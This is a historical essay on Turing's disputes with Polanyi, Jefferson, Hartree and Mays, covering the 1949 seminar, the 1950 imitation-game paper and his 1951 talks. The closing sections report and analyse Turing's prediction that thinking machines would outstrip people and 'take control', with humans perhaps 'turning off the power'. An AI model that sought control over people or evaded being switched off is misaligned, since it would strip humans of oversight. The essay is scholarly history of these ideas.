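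### Whether a mind can be specified

The sharpest dispute came towards the end of the evening. Turing described a machine that takes problems as its objectives and deals with them using rules that differ from those objectives. He compared this with Polanyi's distinction between following rules one knows and mechanically following rules one knows nothing about. If Blum's correction is right, Polanyi answered that Turing was confusing the rules of logic with the rules that determine our behaviour.

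For example, a girl adding 27 and 15 follows a rule of arithmetic when she carries the 1. If she forgets to carry it, she has made a mistake in arithmetic, but her nerve cells have still followed the laws of physics, which they cannot break.

Emmet said that the vital difference seemed to be that a machine is not conscious. Turing replied with a sum on the blackboard, which he could work out consciously or do by habit. He said people should distinguish the method from the nerves, which work unconsciously throughout. His reply largely grants Polanyi's distinction, but a computer has the same two levels, since its program for addition is distinct from its circuits. The reply does not answer Emmet, who wanted to know whether anything in the machine corresponds to the conscious part. Turing only described how the parts fit together in a person.

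Polanyi took Turing to be suggesting that someone could eventually specify the "semantic function", Polanyi's term in the first session for what a person does to give symbols meaning. In a passage of *Personal Knowledge* quoted in Blum's *The Immortality of the Intellect Revived* (2009), he explained that somebody has to recognise the symbols, understand that the axioms assert something and accept that a proof proves something. He told the seminar that the semantic function could not be reduced to rules, and that a machine is "fully specifiable, while a mind is not".

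Turing replied that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. He added that nobody could find the program in "quite a simple machine" from outside, and that we are in the same position with the brain. He argued that this did not mean the mind could not be specified.

A simple example supports him. Imagine a sealed machine that takes any ten-digit number and prints whether it is odd or even, but gives the wrong answer for one number chosen in advance. Its complete program would fit on a postcard, yet an observer who tried one of the ten billion possible inputs every second could need more than three hundred years to find the exception. Long before then, the observer might well conclude that the machine simply tests for odd and even.

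Blum calls Turing's remark about the hidden program "a very important concession", but it is hard to see what Turing conceded. He wanted to show that a thing may follow rules even if nobody can work them out by watching it, and he used the difficulty of finding a program as evidence. The remark does count against Newman's earlier proposal to study a computer from the outside and then use the same methods on the brain. If Turing was right, those methods would often fail even on the computer.

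His reply shows that we cannot conclude that nobody could specify the mind just because nobody has. It does not show that the mind follows a program, so Polanyi could still have been right. But he needed another argument, and he now offered one.

Polanyi said that empirical methods cannot settle a logical problem, so it did not matter what physiologists might one day find. He argued that specifying the mind's operations does not specify the mind itself, because specifying always involves something unspecified. He seems to have meant that any description of a mind needs another mind to understand it, and that this understanding is never part of the description. Mays thought that Turing had missed the point by treating mind and brain as the same thing, when Polanyi had called only the mind unspecifiable.

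The problem is that this argument also applies to machines. A circuit diagram means nothing until somebody understands it, yet Polanyi had just said that a machine can be fully specified. If a computer's specification can be complete without including the reader's understanding, so can the specification of someone else's brain.

Turing felt that Polanyi's argument amounted to saying that "my mind as I know it" cannot be compared to a machine. This reading was a fair way to save the argument, since a person's own understanding is the one thing he can never look at from outside. But the argument would then concern each person's view of himself, and an engineer could not learn from it what a machine could or could not do. Polanyi answered that accepting someone as a person means accepting that he has unspecified functions. This may be true of how we treat one another, but Polanyi gave no reason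 why people could not come to treat a machine the same way.

Turing therefore had the stronger case in both arguments with Polanyi, though he answered Emmet's point about consciousness only indirectly. He returned to all three points in his 1950 paper. Polanyi does not seem to have resented it. He sent Turing a copy of an article he published that year, inscribed "with best thanks".

An unnamed speaker asked for a clearer explanation of why nobody could discover the machine's program, but the minutes record no answer. The discussion returned to memory, and Turing suggested that a machine containing models of nerve cells might help. He asked Young what could serve as the model cells, and they were discussing star-shaped arrangements of nerve cells when the meeting closed. Hodges connects this conversation with the mathematical theory of biological growth that Turing was starting to develop.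 He also remarks on the early use of the phrase "neural networks" in the minutes, where Neumann uses it in connection with attempts to prove a theory of them consistent.

### The evening in December

The best evidence that the argument continued is Bogue's Christmas card to McCulloch, which Swinton found in McCulloch's papers in Philadelphia. Bogue wrote that the discussion took place "a few days ago", which puts it shortly before Christmas. Mostly the same people attended as in October, though Williams also came and Bogue doesn't list Emmet.

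Gonçalves calls this a second edition of the philosophy seminar. Bogue, who was Newman's neighbour, mentions only an "evening discussion", not the seminar or the department, so it might equally have been a private gathering. Nobody is known to have taken minutes.

In a letter written after Turing's death, Jefferson recalled what may have been the same night. Turing had come to Jefferson's house after a meeting in the philosophy department to talk with him and Young over dinner. Some time after midnight, Turing cycled home "through the same winter's rain". Lyn Irvine drew on the letter in her foreword to *Alan M. Turing*, the 1959 biography by Turing's mother, Sara.

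The October minutes record an exchange between Jefferson and Turing about whether people go back over contradictions. In the first session, Turing also spoke directly after Jefferson had said that breathing was mechanical but "Mind" was not. Gonçalves argues that the dinner must have been in December, because October is not winter. He also says that, despite these passages, the October minutes show no exchange between the two men, and concludes that their liveliest arguments must have come later.

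The only remaining evidence for December is the word "winter's". Jefferson wrote it at least four and a half years later, and it could easily describe a wet night in Manchester at the end of October. The mention of the philosophy department points to October, since the minutes place that meeting there and there is no location for the later one on Bogue's card. Young attended both meetings. Gonçalves also supposes that Jefferson drew Turing's attention to the Lister Oration on the night of the dinner. If he did so in October, Turing may have had the full text two months earlier than Gonçalves thinks.

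## Turing's answer to his critics in the 1950 paper

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* came out in the philosophy journal *Mind* in October 1950, a year after the seminar. He spent nearly half of the paper answering nine numbered objections to thinking machines. He quoted Jefferson and Hartree at length but never mentioned Polanyi, though two of his replies address arguments much like Polanyi's.

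### The game and the nine objections

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", so he replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer typed questions from an interrogator, who tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place.

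Later in the paper the machine's rival is a man, and most readers have understood the test as whether an interrogator can tell a machine from a person. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes. According to Gonçalves's *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), machines can now pass, so it took them more than seventy years.

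Turing admitted that a machine might fail the test even though it could think. Its thinking might be so unlike ours that it gave itself away, just as a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow arithmetic. He claimed only that we need not worry about this possibility if a machine passes.

In Turing's sample questions, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the witness replies that it never could write poetry. The interrogator then asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after half a minute the witness gives an answer that is 100 too low. An ordinary person might well give the same answers. The refusal is probably also a joke about Jefferson's demand for a sonnet.

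The table matches each objection with the critic it fits best. Turing named Jefferson or Hartree in only three of the nine, so the other matches are inferred.

| Objection | Nearest critic | Evidence for the match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Theological | Trethowan and other religious critics | Turing named nobody, and had described a religious objection in 1948 |
| 2. "Heads in the sand" | Nobody in particular | A similar objection opens his 1948 report |
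| 3. Mathematical | Polanyi | Polanyi's seminar paper, though Turing had answered the argument in 1947 |
| 4. Consciousness | Jefferson | Turing quoted the Lister Oration |
| 5. Various disabilities | Jefferson | Turing referred back to the same quotation |
| 6. Lady Lovelace's | Hartree | Turing quoted Hartree's book |
| 7. Continuity in the nervous system | Jefferson | The Lister Oration discusses nerve impulses |
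| 8. Informality of behaviour | Polanyi | The seminar minutes record a similar exchange |
| 9. Extrasensory perception | Nobody known | None |

The last objection, about telepathy, has no known source in the quarrel. Turing thought the statistical evidence for telepathy was "overwhelming" and suggested putting the players in a telepathy-proof room.

### The oral examination

Turing called Jefferson's demand for a sonnet written from felt emotion "the argument from consciousness". Blum points out that Emmet had also brought up consciousness at the seminar, but Turing attributed the argument to Jefferson.

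Turing replied that if nothing a machine does can show that it thinks, the only way to be sure is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking. By the same reasoning, the only way to be sure that another man thinks is to be that man. This is solipsism, the view that one can know of no mind except one's own. Turing allowed that it might be the most logical view to hold, but said it made communicating ideas difficult. People usually avoid the problem, he wrote, through "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He was sure that Jefferson was no solipsist, and thought he would probably accept the imitation game as a test.

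Turing pointed out that examiners already use a version of the imitation game in the oral examination, or viva voce, to find out whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". The phrase recalls Descartes's parrot in Jefferson's lecture. Turing imagined an examiner questioning a machine about a sonnet it had written, which began with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day".

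The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then asks whether Mr Pickwick, the genial hero of Dickens's first novel, reminds the witness of Christmas. The witness says that he does, in a way, and the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day. The witness doubts that the examiner is serious, because "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

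The questions gradually rule out simple explanations of the answers. A program that only counted syllables would have accepted "a winter's day". One that also had a list of pleasant and unpleasant words might have rejected it, but would have had trouble with Christmas, which is both wintry and pleasant. The witness draws on metre, manners, a novel and the ordinary meaning of a phrase to answer questions that nobody could have listed in advance. An oral examination can therefore show that a candidate can apply what it knows to new cases. This witness meets Jefferson's demand that a machine "know that it had written" the sonnet, if that means being able to defend its choice of words.

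However, the examiner never asks about feeling, such as what moved the witness to write. Jefferson would have dismissed any answer because he regarded a signal of emotion as "an easy contrivance". Turing took this phrase to mean something like a recording of a person reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on. He did not think Jefferson would apply it to answers as good and as sustained as these. This is a fair objection to the word "easy", but Jefferson could have replied that the answers were still contrived, however difficult they were to produce.

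Jefferson could also have refused to choose between solipsism and the imitation game, because we can have good reasons to believe in other minds without being certain of them. Other people have brains like ours, so their answers are better evidence of feeling than a machine's. Turing's dilemma works only against someone who doesn't count behaviour as evidence at all.

Turing did not claim to have explained consciousness. He wrote that there was "something of a paradox" in any attempt to localise it, but he thought one could answer his question without first solving such mysteries. He may have been thinking of Jefferson's article on Descartes and the soul, a copy of which survives with his offprint of the lecture.

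Jefferson did not concede. In an address of 1953–54, which Gonçalves quotes, he said that people like Turing believed "we have no right to deny self-consciousness to the machines" because machines could make choices. Turing's argument actually depended on how well a machine could answer questions, not on whether it could make choices.

### Strawberries, mistakes and nerves

Turing used the heading "arguments from various disabilities" for objections that a machine might do many things but would never do some particular one, such as be kind, tell right from wrong, fall in love, or enjoy strawberries and cream. He thought people were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and useless for any job but their own. He compared these people to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

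Turing's point about storage is a good reply to the claim that machines cannot behave in varied ways, because a computer with more storage can do more things, but it is a poor reply to the claim that they cannot enjoy anything, since nobody has shown that storage has anything to do with pleasure. Turing said that a machine might be made to enjoy strawberries and cream, but that trying to do this would be idiotic. He recognised that many of these objections were disguised forms of the argument from consciousness. If he explained how a machine might do something it supposedly could not, he wrote, people would think the method "rather base" simply because it was mechanical.

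Turing answered the claim that machines cannot make mistakes by distinguishing two kinds of error. A machine makes an error of functioning when a part fails. It makes an error of conclusion when it works perfectly but produces a false statement, as it sometimes will if it generalises from experience. Polanyi had based his seminar argument on a machine that never breaks down, but on Turing's distinction even that machine could make errors of conclusion.

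Jefferson had also stressed that nerve impulses are partly chemical, and Gonçalves reads the objection from continuity in the nervous system as Turing's version of this point. Turing agreed that chemical phenomena in the nervous system were "at least as important as electrical". He also agreed that the nervous system was continuous, and that a small error in the size of an impulse might make a large difference to what followed. But he denied that an interrogator could take advantage of this.

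Turing's example was the differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuously varying quantities and is therefore slightly inaccurate. A digital computer could not predict exactly what value such a machine would give for π, but it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06 respectively. Its answers would then vary in much the same way, and an interrogator would find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart.

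The example shows that a digital machine can imitate a continuous one without copying it exactly. But it is an easy case, because an engineer can measure how the analyser's answers vary, and nobody could have done the same for a brain in 1950. It also concerns only what an interrogator can detect, so it does not settle whether the machine feels anything.

### Rules, theorems and surprises

In discussing the mathematical objection, Turing preferred his own 1936 theorem to Gödel's because his was directly about machines. For any machine that answers yes-or-no questions, a mathematician can describe a related machine and ask the first whether the second will ever answer yes. The first machine must either answer wrongly or never answer.

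Turing's short reply was that people had only asserted, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has no such limits. But he thought the objection deserved a fuller answer. He accepted that our feeling of superiority when we catch a machine out in this way is genuine, but pointed out that we often give wrong answers ourselves. He added that we triumph over only one machine at a time, and another might answer the question correctly. There might be people cleverer than any given machine, he wrote, but there might also be other machines cleverer than those people.

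Polanyi had insisted at the seminar that no set of rules can capture a mind. In the 1950 paper Turing agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every situation. A driver may know to stop at red and go at green, but not what to do if a fault shows both lights together. Turing disputed the conclusion that people therefore cannot be machines. As he stated it, the argument is that a man who followed definite rules would be a machine, but there are no such rules, so men are not machines. This is like arguing that the street must be dry because rain makes it wet and it hasn't rained.

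Turing thought the argument seemed plausible because people confuse rules of conduct, which a person can consciously follow, with the laws of nature that govern the body. "If you pinch him he will squeak" is one of these laws. An argument from the absence of such laws would be logically valid, but nobody could establish its premise, since no amount of searching would show that there were none left to find.

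He backed this up with a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next one. The minutes published as *The Mind and the Computing Machine* show that he had used much the same argument against Polanyi, and that they also argued over the two kinds of rule. If Blum's correction to the minutes is right, Polanyi had accused Turing of confusing the two kinds, the same accusation Turing made against his opponents in the 1950 paper.

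Turing treated Hartree more gently. He quoted Hartree's remark that machines might one day learn and said he was in "thorough agreement". He then went further, arguing that Babbage's engine was universal, so with enough speed and storage it could have imitated any digital machine that learned. The machines that Hartree thought could not learn might therefore "in a sense" have had the ability already. This argument assumes that some digital machine can learn, which was still an open question.

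Turing also considered the complaint that a machine can never surprise us. He said that machines surprised him often, largely because he did his calculations in a hurry. Hartree could have answered that more careful calculation would have prevented those surprises. Turing's better reply was that people wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. The Manchester mathematicians knew every instruction in their program for testing large numbers, but they still had to run it to find out which numbers were prime.

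At the end of the paper he returned to learning, proposing to build a machine with a mind like a child's and educate it, partly through rewards and punishments. He had taught one simple machine a few things this way, but said his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He wrote that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Abramson (2011), in *Descartes' influence on Turing*, argues that Turing considered this necessary for thought, and that a thinking machine must be unpredictable even to someone who has its program.

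Turing used the teacher's ignorance of what happens inside the machine to answer Lovelace, and did not present it as a danger. In one version of his scheme, the machine does its homework when told to because it accepts that everything its teacher says is true. He did not discuss what the machine would do if it stopped believing the teacher. He wrote that "we may hope" machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields.

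### Religion and man's "commanding position"

The theological objection is that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God has given to people but not to animals or machines. Turing did not believe any part of this, but answered it in theological terms. He said it restricted God's power, since God could give an elephant a soul if its brain were good enough to serve one, and could do the same for a machine. He argued that building thinking machines would not usurp God's power any more than having children does, because in both cases people would be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates".

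This answers the charge of irreverence that he had described in his 1948 report. It does not answer Jefferson's complaint that the comparison with machines wears away beliefs on which good conduct depends, or Trethowan, who had written about free persons and what their rulers might come to believe. Turing came closest to replying to them in a passage defending his own predictions. He saw no useful purpose in concealing his beliefs, and wrote that "no harm can result" from conjectures as long as people keep them separate from proved facts. But his critics feared harm from people who believed the conjectures, and labelling them as unproved would not prevent that harm.

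Turing named the next objection after the ostrich's supposed habit of hiding its head in the sand. It holds that "the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful", so we should hope and believe that they cannot think. He said people seldom put it so openly, but that it influenced most of those who thought about the question at all. They want man to rank above all other creatures, he wrote, and would prefer proof that he must, "for then there is no danger of him losing his commanding position". Turing thought the feeling was likely to be strong in intellectual people, because they value thinking more than others do.

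Turing thought the argument too insubstantial to need refuting. "Consolation would be more appropriate", he wrote, and suggested looking for it in the transmigration of souls, the passing of a soul into a new body after death. The joke follows from his reply to the theologians, because if machines can have souls, a person who resents them might be reborn as one.

The objection combines a prediction, that thinking machines would have dreadful consequences, with the conclusion that they are impossible. Turing was right to reject the conclusion, since dreading something does not make it impossible. But he did not dispute the prediction. If man's position is safe only as long as machines cannot think, a reader persuaded by the rest of the paper that they could must regard that position as open to challenge. Turing did not spell this out and moved on to the mathematical objection.

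Most of this passage was not new. In 1948 Turing had described people's unwillingness to admit a rival in intelligence and set it aside as emotional. He thought then that it was as common among intellectual people as among others, and in 1950 he added that intellectual people might feel it more strongly. The phrase "commanding position" was also new, and it extended the fear from intelligence to power. Trethowan had written of hostile machines in the meantime, and Turing's references included the chapters on machines in Butler's *Erewhon*, though he did not discuss the novel in the text. The press controversy may therefore have affected how he expressed the fear, but he had described the fear itself before the controversy began.

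In *Irony with a Point*, Gonçalves treats the 1948 and 1950 passages and the 1951 talks as one continuous satire on intellectuals who guard their power. The continuity is real, but Turing wrote that the fear affected "most of us" and mentioned intellectuals only as people likely to feel it strongly.

### What provoked the paper

Historians credit different critics with provoking Turing. Gonçalves reports that Swinton, in *Alan Turing's Manchester*, wrote that "Jefferson's obtuseness" led Turing to develop the test, but did not explain why he thought so. Hodges wrote that Polanyi encouraged Turing to publish. Both could be right, since Jefferson may have annoyed Turing into writing the paper and Polanyi may have urged him to publish it. Gonçalves cites no document from 1949 or 1950 for either claim.

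The best physical evidence is Turing's copy of the Lister Oration. Abramson examined it and found two heavy pencil lines in the margins. One is beside the demand for a sonnet, which Turing quoted. The other is beside Jefferson's account of Descartes's language test, and whoever drew it pressed so hard that the dent goes through five pages. Abramson concludes that Descartes's test, as Jefferson described it, was the likely origin of Turing's.

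Turing probably drew the lines, as the archive believes, but they can't be identified by handwriting. Robin Gandy, Turing's friend and executor, could also have drawn them, since he owned the offprint before it came to King's College in 1996 and wrote about the 1950 paper himself. The lines are undated, and Gonçalves's date of about Christmas 1949 is an inference.

Turing had worked out much of the imitation game a year before Jefferson spoke. At the end of his 1948 report, he described a version with chess, in which a weak player sits in one room and tries to tell whether the moves from another room come from a second weak player or from someone working through a machine's instructions by hand. The important change in the 1950 paper was to replace chess with conversation.

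Gonçalves credits this change partly to Polanyi, who he thinks convinced Turing that chess would not impress philosophers because its rules can be specified. His evidence is a passage Polanyi published in 1958. Turing had another reason, which Gonçalves also quotes. In 1948 he had written that learning languages would be the most impressive of the possible fields because it was "the most human of these activities". He also did not give up chess, since one of the sample questions in the 1950 paper is a chess problem, and on the last page he suggested trying chess and English side by side.

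Gonçalves also argues that Jefferson's toy tortoise inspired the woman in the game. Jefferson had set a real tortoise beside an imitation and remarked on the strange effects of sex hormones. On this reading, Turing set a real woman beside an imitation to show that a machine could learn even the behaviour that Jefferson put down to hormones. This would explain why Turing brought sex into the game, but he never mentioned the tortoise, and neither of the pencil lines is beside the passage about it. The roles also differ, because Jefferson's real tortoise judged the toy, while Turing's woman competes with the machine and a third person judges them both.

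In a recollection published in 1996 and cited by Gonçalves, Gandy said Turing had intended the paper "not so much as a penetrating contribution to philosophy but as propaganda". Turing wanted philosophers, mathematicians and scientists to take seriously the idea that computers could behave intelligently. He wrote the paper quickly and with enjoyment, and read passages aloud to Gandy with a smile and sometimes a giggle.

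Gandy was recalling events more than forty years later, but the paper supports him. Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", and described two of his paragraphs as "recitations tending to produce belief". Gonçalves identifies the people Turing wanted to persuade as Hartree, Polanyi and Jefferson. Gandy named none of them, and Turing would hardly have needed to publish in a journal to convince only three acquaintances. The quotations prove that Turing was answering Jefferson and Hartree, and the minutes make it likely that he also had Polanyi in mind. It is much less certain that the three men gave him the idea of the game.

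### Worsley's letter and Mays's reply

Some early readers accepted the game as Turing offered it. Beatrice Worsley wrote to him that she was still trying to think of a property of the human mind that the game could not duplicate. She felt that if there was one, it must lie "in the direction of spontaneity" (quoted in Swinton, 2024, *Prepare Problems for the Brain to Solve*).

Wolfe Mays, the Manchester lecturer who had attended the seminar, was much less friendly in his reply, *Can Machines Think?*, published in the journal Philosophy in 1952. He began with the dictionary, which defined a machine by contrast with a being that has life, consciousness and will. By that definition, a thinking machine is a contradiction in terms. The argument is weak, because Turing had predicted that the use of words would change, and a definition does not limit what engineers will be able to build. Mays himself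 suggested another word, "robots", for devices that behaved as people do.

Mays's defense of Jefferson was stronger. He pointed out that we can know our own minds directly and other people's indirectly, so Jefferson could reject both solipsism and the imitation game. Mays said that Jefferson's claim was about causes and that its key word was "felt". A machine's performance in the oral examination was therefore irrelevant, since a bank of relays or monkeys at typewriters might have produced the same sonnet.

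The example of the monkeys undermines the argument, because they might type a sonnet by luck but could not then answer questions about it. Mays's example of a man who picks the Derby winner by sticking a pin in a newspaper has the same problem. One lucky pick shows no judgment, but picking winners all season would need an explanation other than luck. Mays was still right that this explanation might not involve feeling.

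He also complained that Turing described machines in words that properly apply to minds, such as "punished" and "deliberately". He said that Turing and Jefferson were speaking "two different languages", one about physical behaviour and the other about private experience. Turing had anticipated part of the complaint about wording by stating that his definitions of reward and punishment "do not presuppose any feelings" in the machine, but he had been less careful with the other words.

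Mays doubted that computers could grow large enough for Turing's purposes, and joked about one the size of the Empire State Building that took its power from Niagara Falls. On his last page, he feared that once the ideas of cybernetics had reached the lower grades of the Civil Service, officials might treat people as mechanical objects more than ever before. He imagined a "benevolent dictatorship" like the one in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which men seemed little more than "inefficient digital computers". Like Jefferson, he was afraid of what people would do to one another if they believed Turing, and he did not warn that the machines might take control.

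## What the 1951 takeover remarks owe to the quarrel

Unlike Jefferson and Mays, Turing spoke in 1951 about what thinking machines themselves might do to people. He was on good terms with Jefferson at the time. The Royal Society elected Turing a Fellow that March, and Jefferson wrote on the 10th to congratulate him. In the letter, which Gonçalves quotes, Jefferson hoped that "all your valves are glowing with satisfaction" and sending signals that seemed to Turing to mean pleasure and pride, but added "but don't be deceived!"

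In 1949 Jefferson had said that a machine might signal feelings without having any, and that it could not grieve when its valves fused. Now he made the same point as a joke, with Turing as the machine. The joke works only because both men assumed that Turing was really pleased, although Jefferson could no more observe Turing's pleasure than a machine's. Turing had made a similar argument in his 1950 paper. Two months before the broadcast they were still teasing each other about whether machines could feel, which is a different question from whether machines might surpass people.

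### The May broadcast

Turing nearly missed his chance to speak on the radio. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot tells the story in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Archibald Clow, a BBC producer looking for new speakers, met Turing in Manchester in 1950. He told Christopher Holme, a senior colleague, that Turing had a lively mind but "a definite hesitation in his speech", and did not recommend him. Clow added that Turing did not seem keen to discuss the ideas in his *Mind* paper and would rather keep to the mechanical facts. He suspected that the paper had been poorly received and that this was making Turing "excessively cautious".

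Holme overruled him, wanting Turing to have every opportunity to develop his argument, even if it took more than one talk. He thought a fairly wide audience could follow it. Clow was only guessing about the paper's reception. According to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, someone wrote to Turing that the philosopher Bertrand Russell "enjoyed it very much". But if Clow judged Turing's mood correctly, Turing did not approach the BBC eager to warn the public about anything.

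Turing's talk was one of five by computer pioneers. It lasted about twenty minutes, and the Third Programme broadcast it on 15 May and again on 3 July. Jones gives an estimate of around 90,000 listeners for a 1949 broadcast on that service. Copeland's introduction to the talk, *Can Digital Computers Think? (1951)*, calls it the second in the series, but Jones's dates put it third, after Hartree on 5 May and Newman on 8 May.

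Jefferson had already argued the opposite case on the same service, in a talk on 14 September 1949 with the same title as his Lister Oration. The BBC's magazine The Listener printed the talk the following week. The passages Jones quotes show that Jefferson retold the story of the toy tortoise.

By May 1951, Turing's most immediate opponent was Hartree. Ten days before Turing spoke, Hartree told listeners that a machine playing games would come very near to what people ordinarily call thinking, and that he understood Turing would be talking about this. He then reminded them that Lovelace's words still applied. Turing replied that a machine can certainly do only what we order it to do, but that we need not suppose "we know what we are doing" when we give the orders. He made this point to argue that machines could be original. He could also have used it as a warning, since people who do not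 know where their orders will lead may not like the result, but he did not.

Turing gave his warning while discussing why people dislike the idea of a thinking machine. He said such a machine might be cleverer than people, "and then where should we be?" He thought the whole species would feel humbled even if people stayed in charge, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He compared this with the possibility that the pig or the rat might supersede us. Hardly anyone disputes that possibility, he said, but nobody worries about it because pigs and rats have lived alongside us for so long without becoming much more intelligent.

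Turing thought the danger from machines was "much closer". If it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years, which made it "remote but not astronomically remote" and "certainly something which can give us anxiety". He gave a thousand years as an outer limit, not as an estimate of when the danger would come. In the same talk he said that by the end of the century a machine could probably answer typed questions so well that people would find it extremely difficult to tell from a man.

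This was a change from his earlier writings. In the 1948 report he had called the fear of a rival purely emotional, and in the 1950 paper he had suggested consoling the people who felt it. In both he rejected the conclusion that thinking machines must be impossible, but he did not consider whether the fear was justified. In the broadcast he decided that it was.

Turing then said that speakers and writers on the subject usually offered "a grain of comfort" by naming some particularly human characteristic that no machine could imitate, such as writing good English, feeling the influence of sex-appeal or smoking a pipe. He said he could offer no such comfort, because he did not believe there were any such limits. He hoped that nobody would put much effort into copying human characteristics that were not intellectual, such as the shape of the body. He thought the results would have something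 like "the unpleasant quality of artificial flowers".

### The talk to the '51 Society

Turing's other talk was blunter, and its date is much less certain. Gonçalves calls it a second BBC broadcast of 1951. The archive's catalogue entry for Turing's typescripts calls it a lecture to the '51 Society at Manchester and does not mention a broadcast. Both may be right, because the '51 Society was a radio programme. Copeland's introduction to the talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory (c.1951)*, explains that the BBC's Home Service made the programme at its Manchester studio and named it after the year it began. A guest gave a talk, and a panel discussed it.

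The BBC therefore probably broadcast what Turing said, but nobody seems to have established when. Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum, calls a January 1952 discussion Turing's second broadcast, which leaves no room for another in 1951 unless she was counting only the Third Programme. The archive's "c. 1951" is only an estimate. The programme was still on the air in March 1958, according to a Wolfson College, Oxford, catalogue entry for one of its discussions, *National Superiority and Inferiority*. Turing could have given his talk at any time between the start of the programme and his death in June 1954. His mother called the May talk his first broadcast. If she was right, any broadcast of the '51 Society talk came later.

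The answer affects any estimate of how many people heard him. According to Jones, the BBC estimated in 1949 that the Home Service had 39 per cent of its radio audience and the Third Programme 1 per cent, so even a programme broadcast only in the north of England might have reached more people than the talk in May.

According to Copeland, the panel's regular members included Newman, Polanyi and Peter Hilton, a younger mathematician in Newman's department who had worked with Newman and Turing at Bletchley Park. Copeland does not name Jefferson among the regulars. Polanyi may have missed the evening when Turing spoke, but the programme gave him and Turing a place to continue the argument they had begun at the seminar.

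Turing set out to challenge the saying "You cannot make a machine to think for you". As in his earlier work, he wanted a machine that learned from experience, but he added a suggestion that appears nowhere else in his writings. The machine would keep "indexes of experiences", ordered lists of the situations it had been in. Each entry would record the main features of the situation, what the machine did and whether the result was good or bad. The machine could start out fairly simple and, with suitable experience, learn to deal with many more situations.

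Turing then assumed "for the sake of argument" that such machines were possible, and asked what would follow if people built them. He expected great opposition, unless religious toleration had advanced a long way since Galileo's time. Intellectuals would object too, for fear of losing their jobs. He thought this fear was probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying and to keep up with them.

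Turing said that once machines had begun to think, it would probably not take them long "to outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could talk to one another "to sharpen their wits". We would therefore have to expect them "to take control" at some stage, as Butler describes in *Erewhon*.

Turing's reasons for expecting machines to overtake people are fairly good. A person spends decades learning and then dies, and the next generation has to learn most of it again. A machine that did not die could keep adding to what it knew, and other machines could learn from it. So if machines ever reached our level, there would be no obvious reason for their progress to stop there.

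The step from overtaking people to controlling them is weaker, because Turing wrote "therefore" without explaining why greater intelligence should lead to control. Clever people often work for less clever ones, and a machine might not want to control anybody. The reference to Butler offers a partial explanation, because the professor in *Erewhon* traces the machines' power to the people who spend their lives tending them. In his account, machines do not need to want power, and switching them off would not help because people could no longer manage without them. But people would then lose control through dependence, which does not require very intelligent machines.

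### The remarks and their earlier sources

The table gives the earliest known source for each element of the two talks and the nearest parallel in what Turing's critics said or wrote from June 1949 on.

| Element | Talk | Earliest known source | Nearest parallel among the critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines outthink people, who feel humbled | Broadcast | Turing's 1948 report | None |
| Another species might supersede us | Broadcast | Turing's 1948 report | None |
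| People keep machines subservient | Broadcast | Turing's 1947 lecture, on treating machines "as slaves" | None |
| People turn off the power | Broadcast | None found | None |
| No "grain of comfort" about sex-appeal or good English | Broadcast | Jefferson's lecture, June 1949 | Jefferson's list of what no mechanism could feel |
| Religious opposition | '51 Society | Turing's 1948 report | Trethowan's letter, June 1949 |
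| Intellectuals fear for their jobs | '51 Society | Turing's 1947 lecture | None |
| Machines do not die | '51 Society | None found | None |
| Machines sharpen their wits on one another | '51 Society | Turing's sonnet remark, June 1949 | Jefferson's demand for a sonnet, which prompted the remark |
| *Erewhon*, by name | '51 Society | Trethowan's letter, June 1949 | The same letter and the British Medical Journal's editorial |
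| Machines take control | '51 Society | None found in Turing's earlier work | Trethowan on "the possible hostility of the machines" |

Turing had written or spoken about five of these eleven elements before Jefferson's lecture. Four others appear in his work only after the lecture and have some parallel in the quarrel. The remaining two, switching off the power and the machines' freedom from death, have no known source in his earlier work or in the quarrel.

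The machines' conversations are only loosely linked to the sonnet remark. In June 1949 Turing had joked that a machine would appreciate another machine's sonnet better than people would. In the later talk he again imagined machines as one another's best company, with people struggling to follow them. But he had already connected intelligence with company in his 1948 report, where he wrote that "the isolated man does not develop any intellectual power", and he needed only to apply this to machines. The conversations may therefore owe nothing to Jefferson.

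### Butler and the idea of machines in control

The best evidence that the quarrel gave Turing the idea of a takeover is the order of events. Nobody has found him saying before 1951 that machines would take control. In his 1947 lecture he said that the ACE would "take over the functions" of the people who ran it, meaning their jobs. In 1948 he wrote about a rival that might supersede humans. In June 1949 Trethowan and the British Medical Journal both brought up Butler's novel as a warning. Turing listed Butler's chapters on machines among the references to his 1950 paper, and in the '51 Society talk he named the novel and said that the machines would take control.

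However, Turing had known *Erewhon* for some twenty years by then. His mother, Sara, wrote after his death that in his late teens he was particularly fond of it and of Dickens's *The Pickwick Papers*. She thought that Butler "possibly set him to think" about building an intelligent machine. The 1950 paper gives some support to her memory of his reading, since its examiner asks the machine about Mr Pickwick and its references include Butler.

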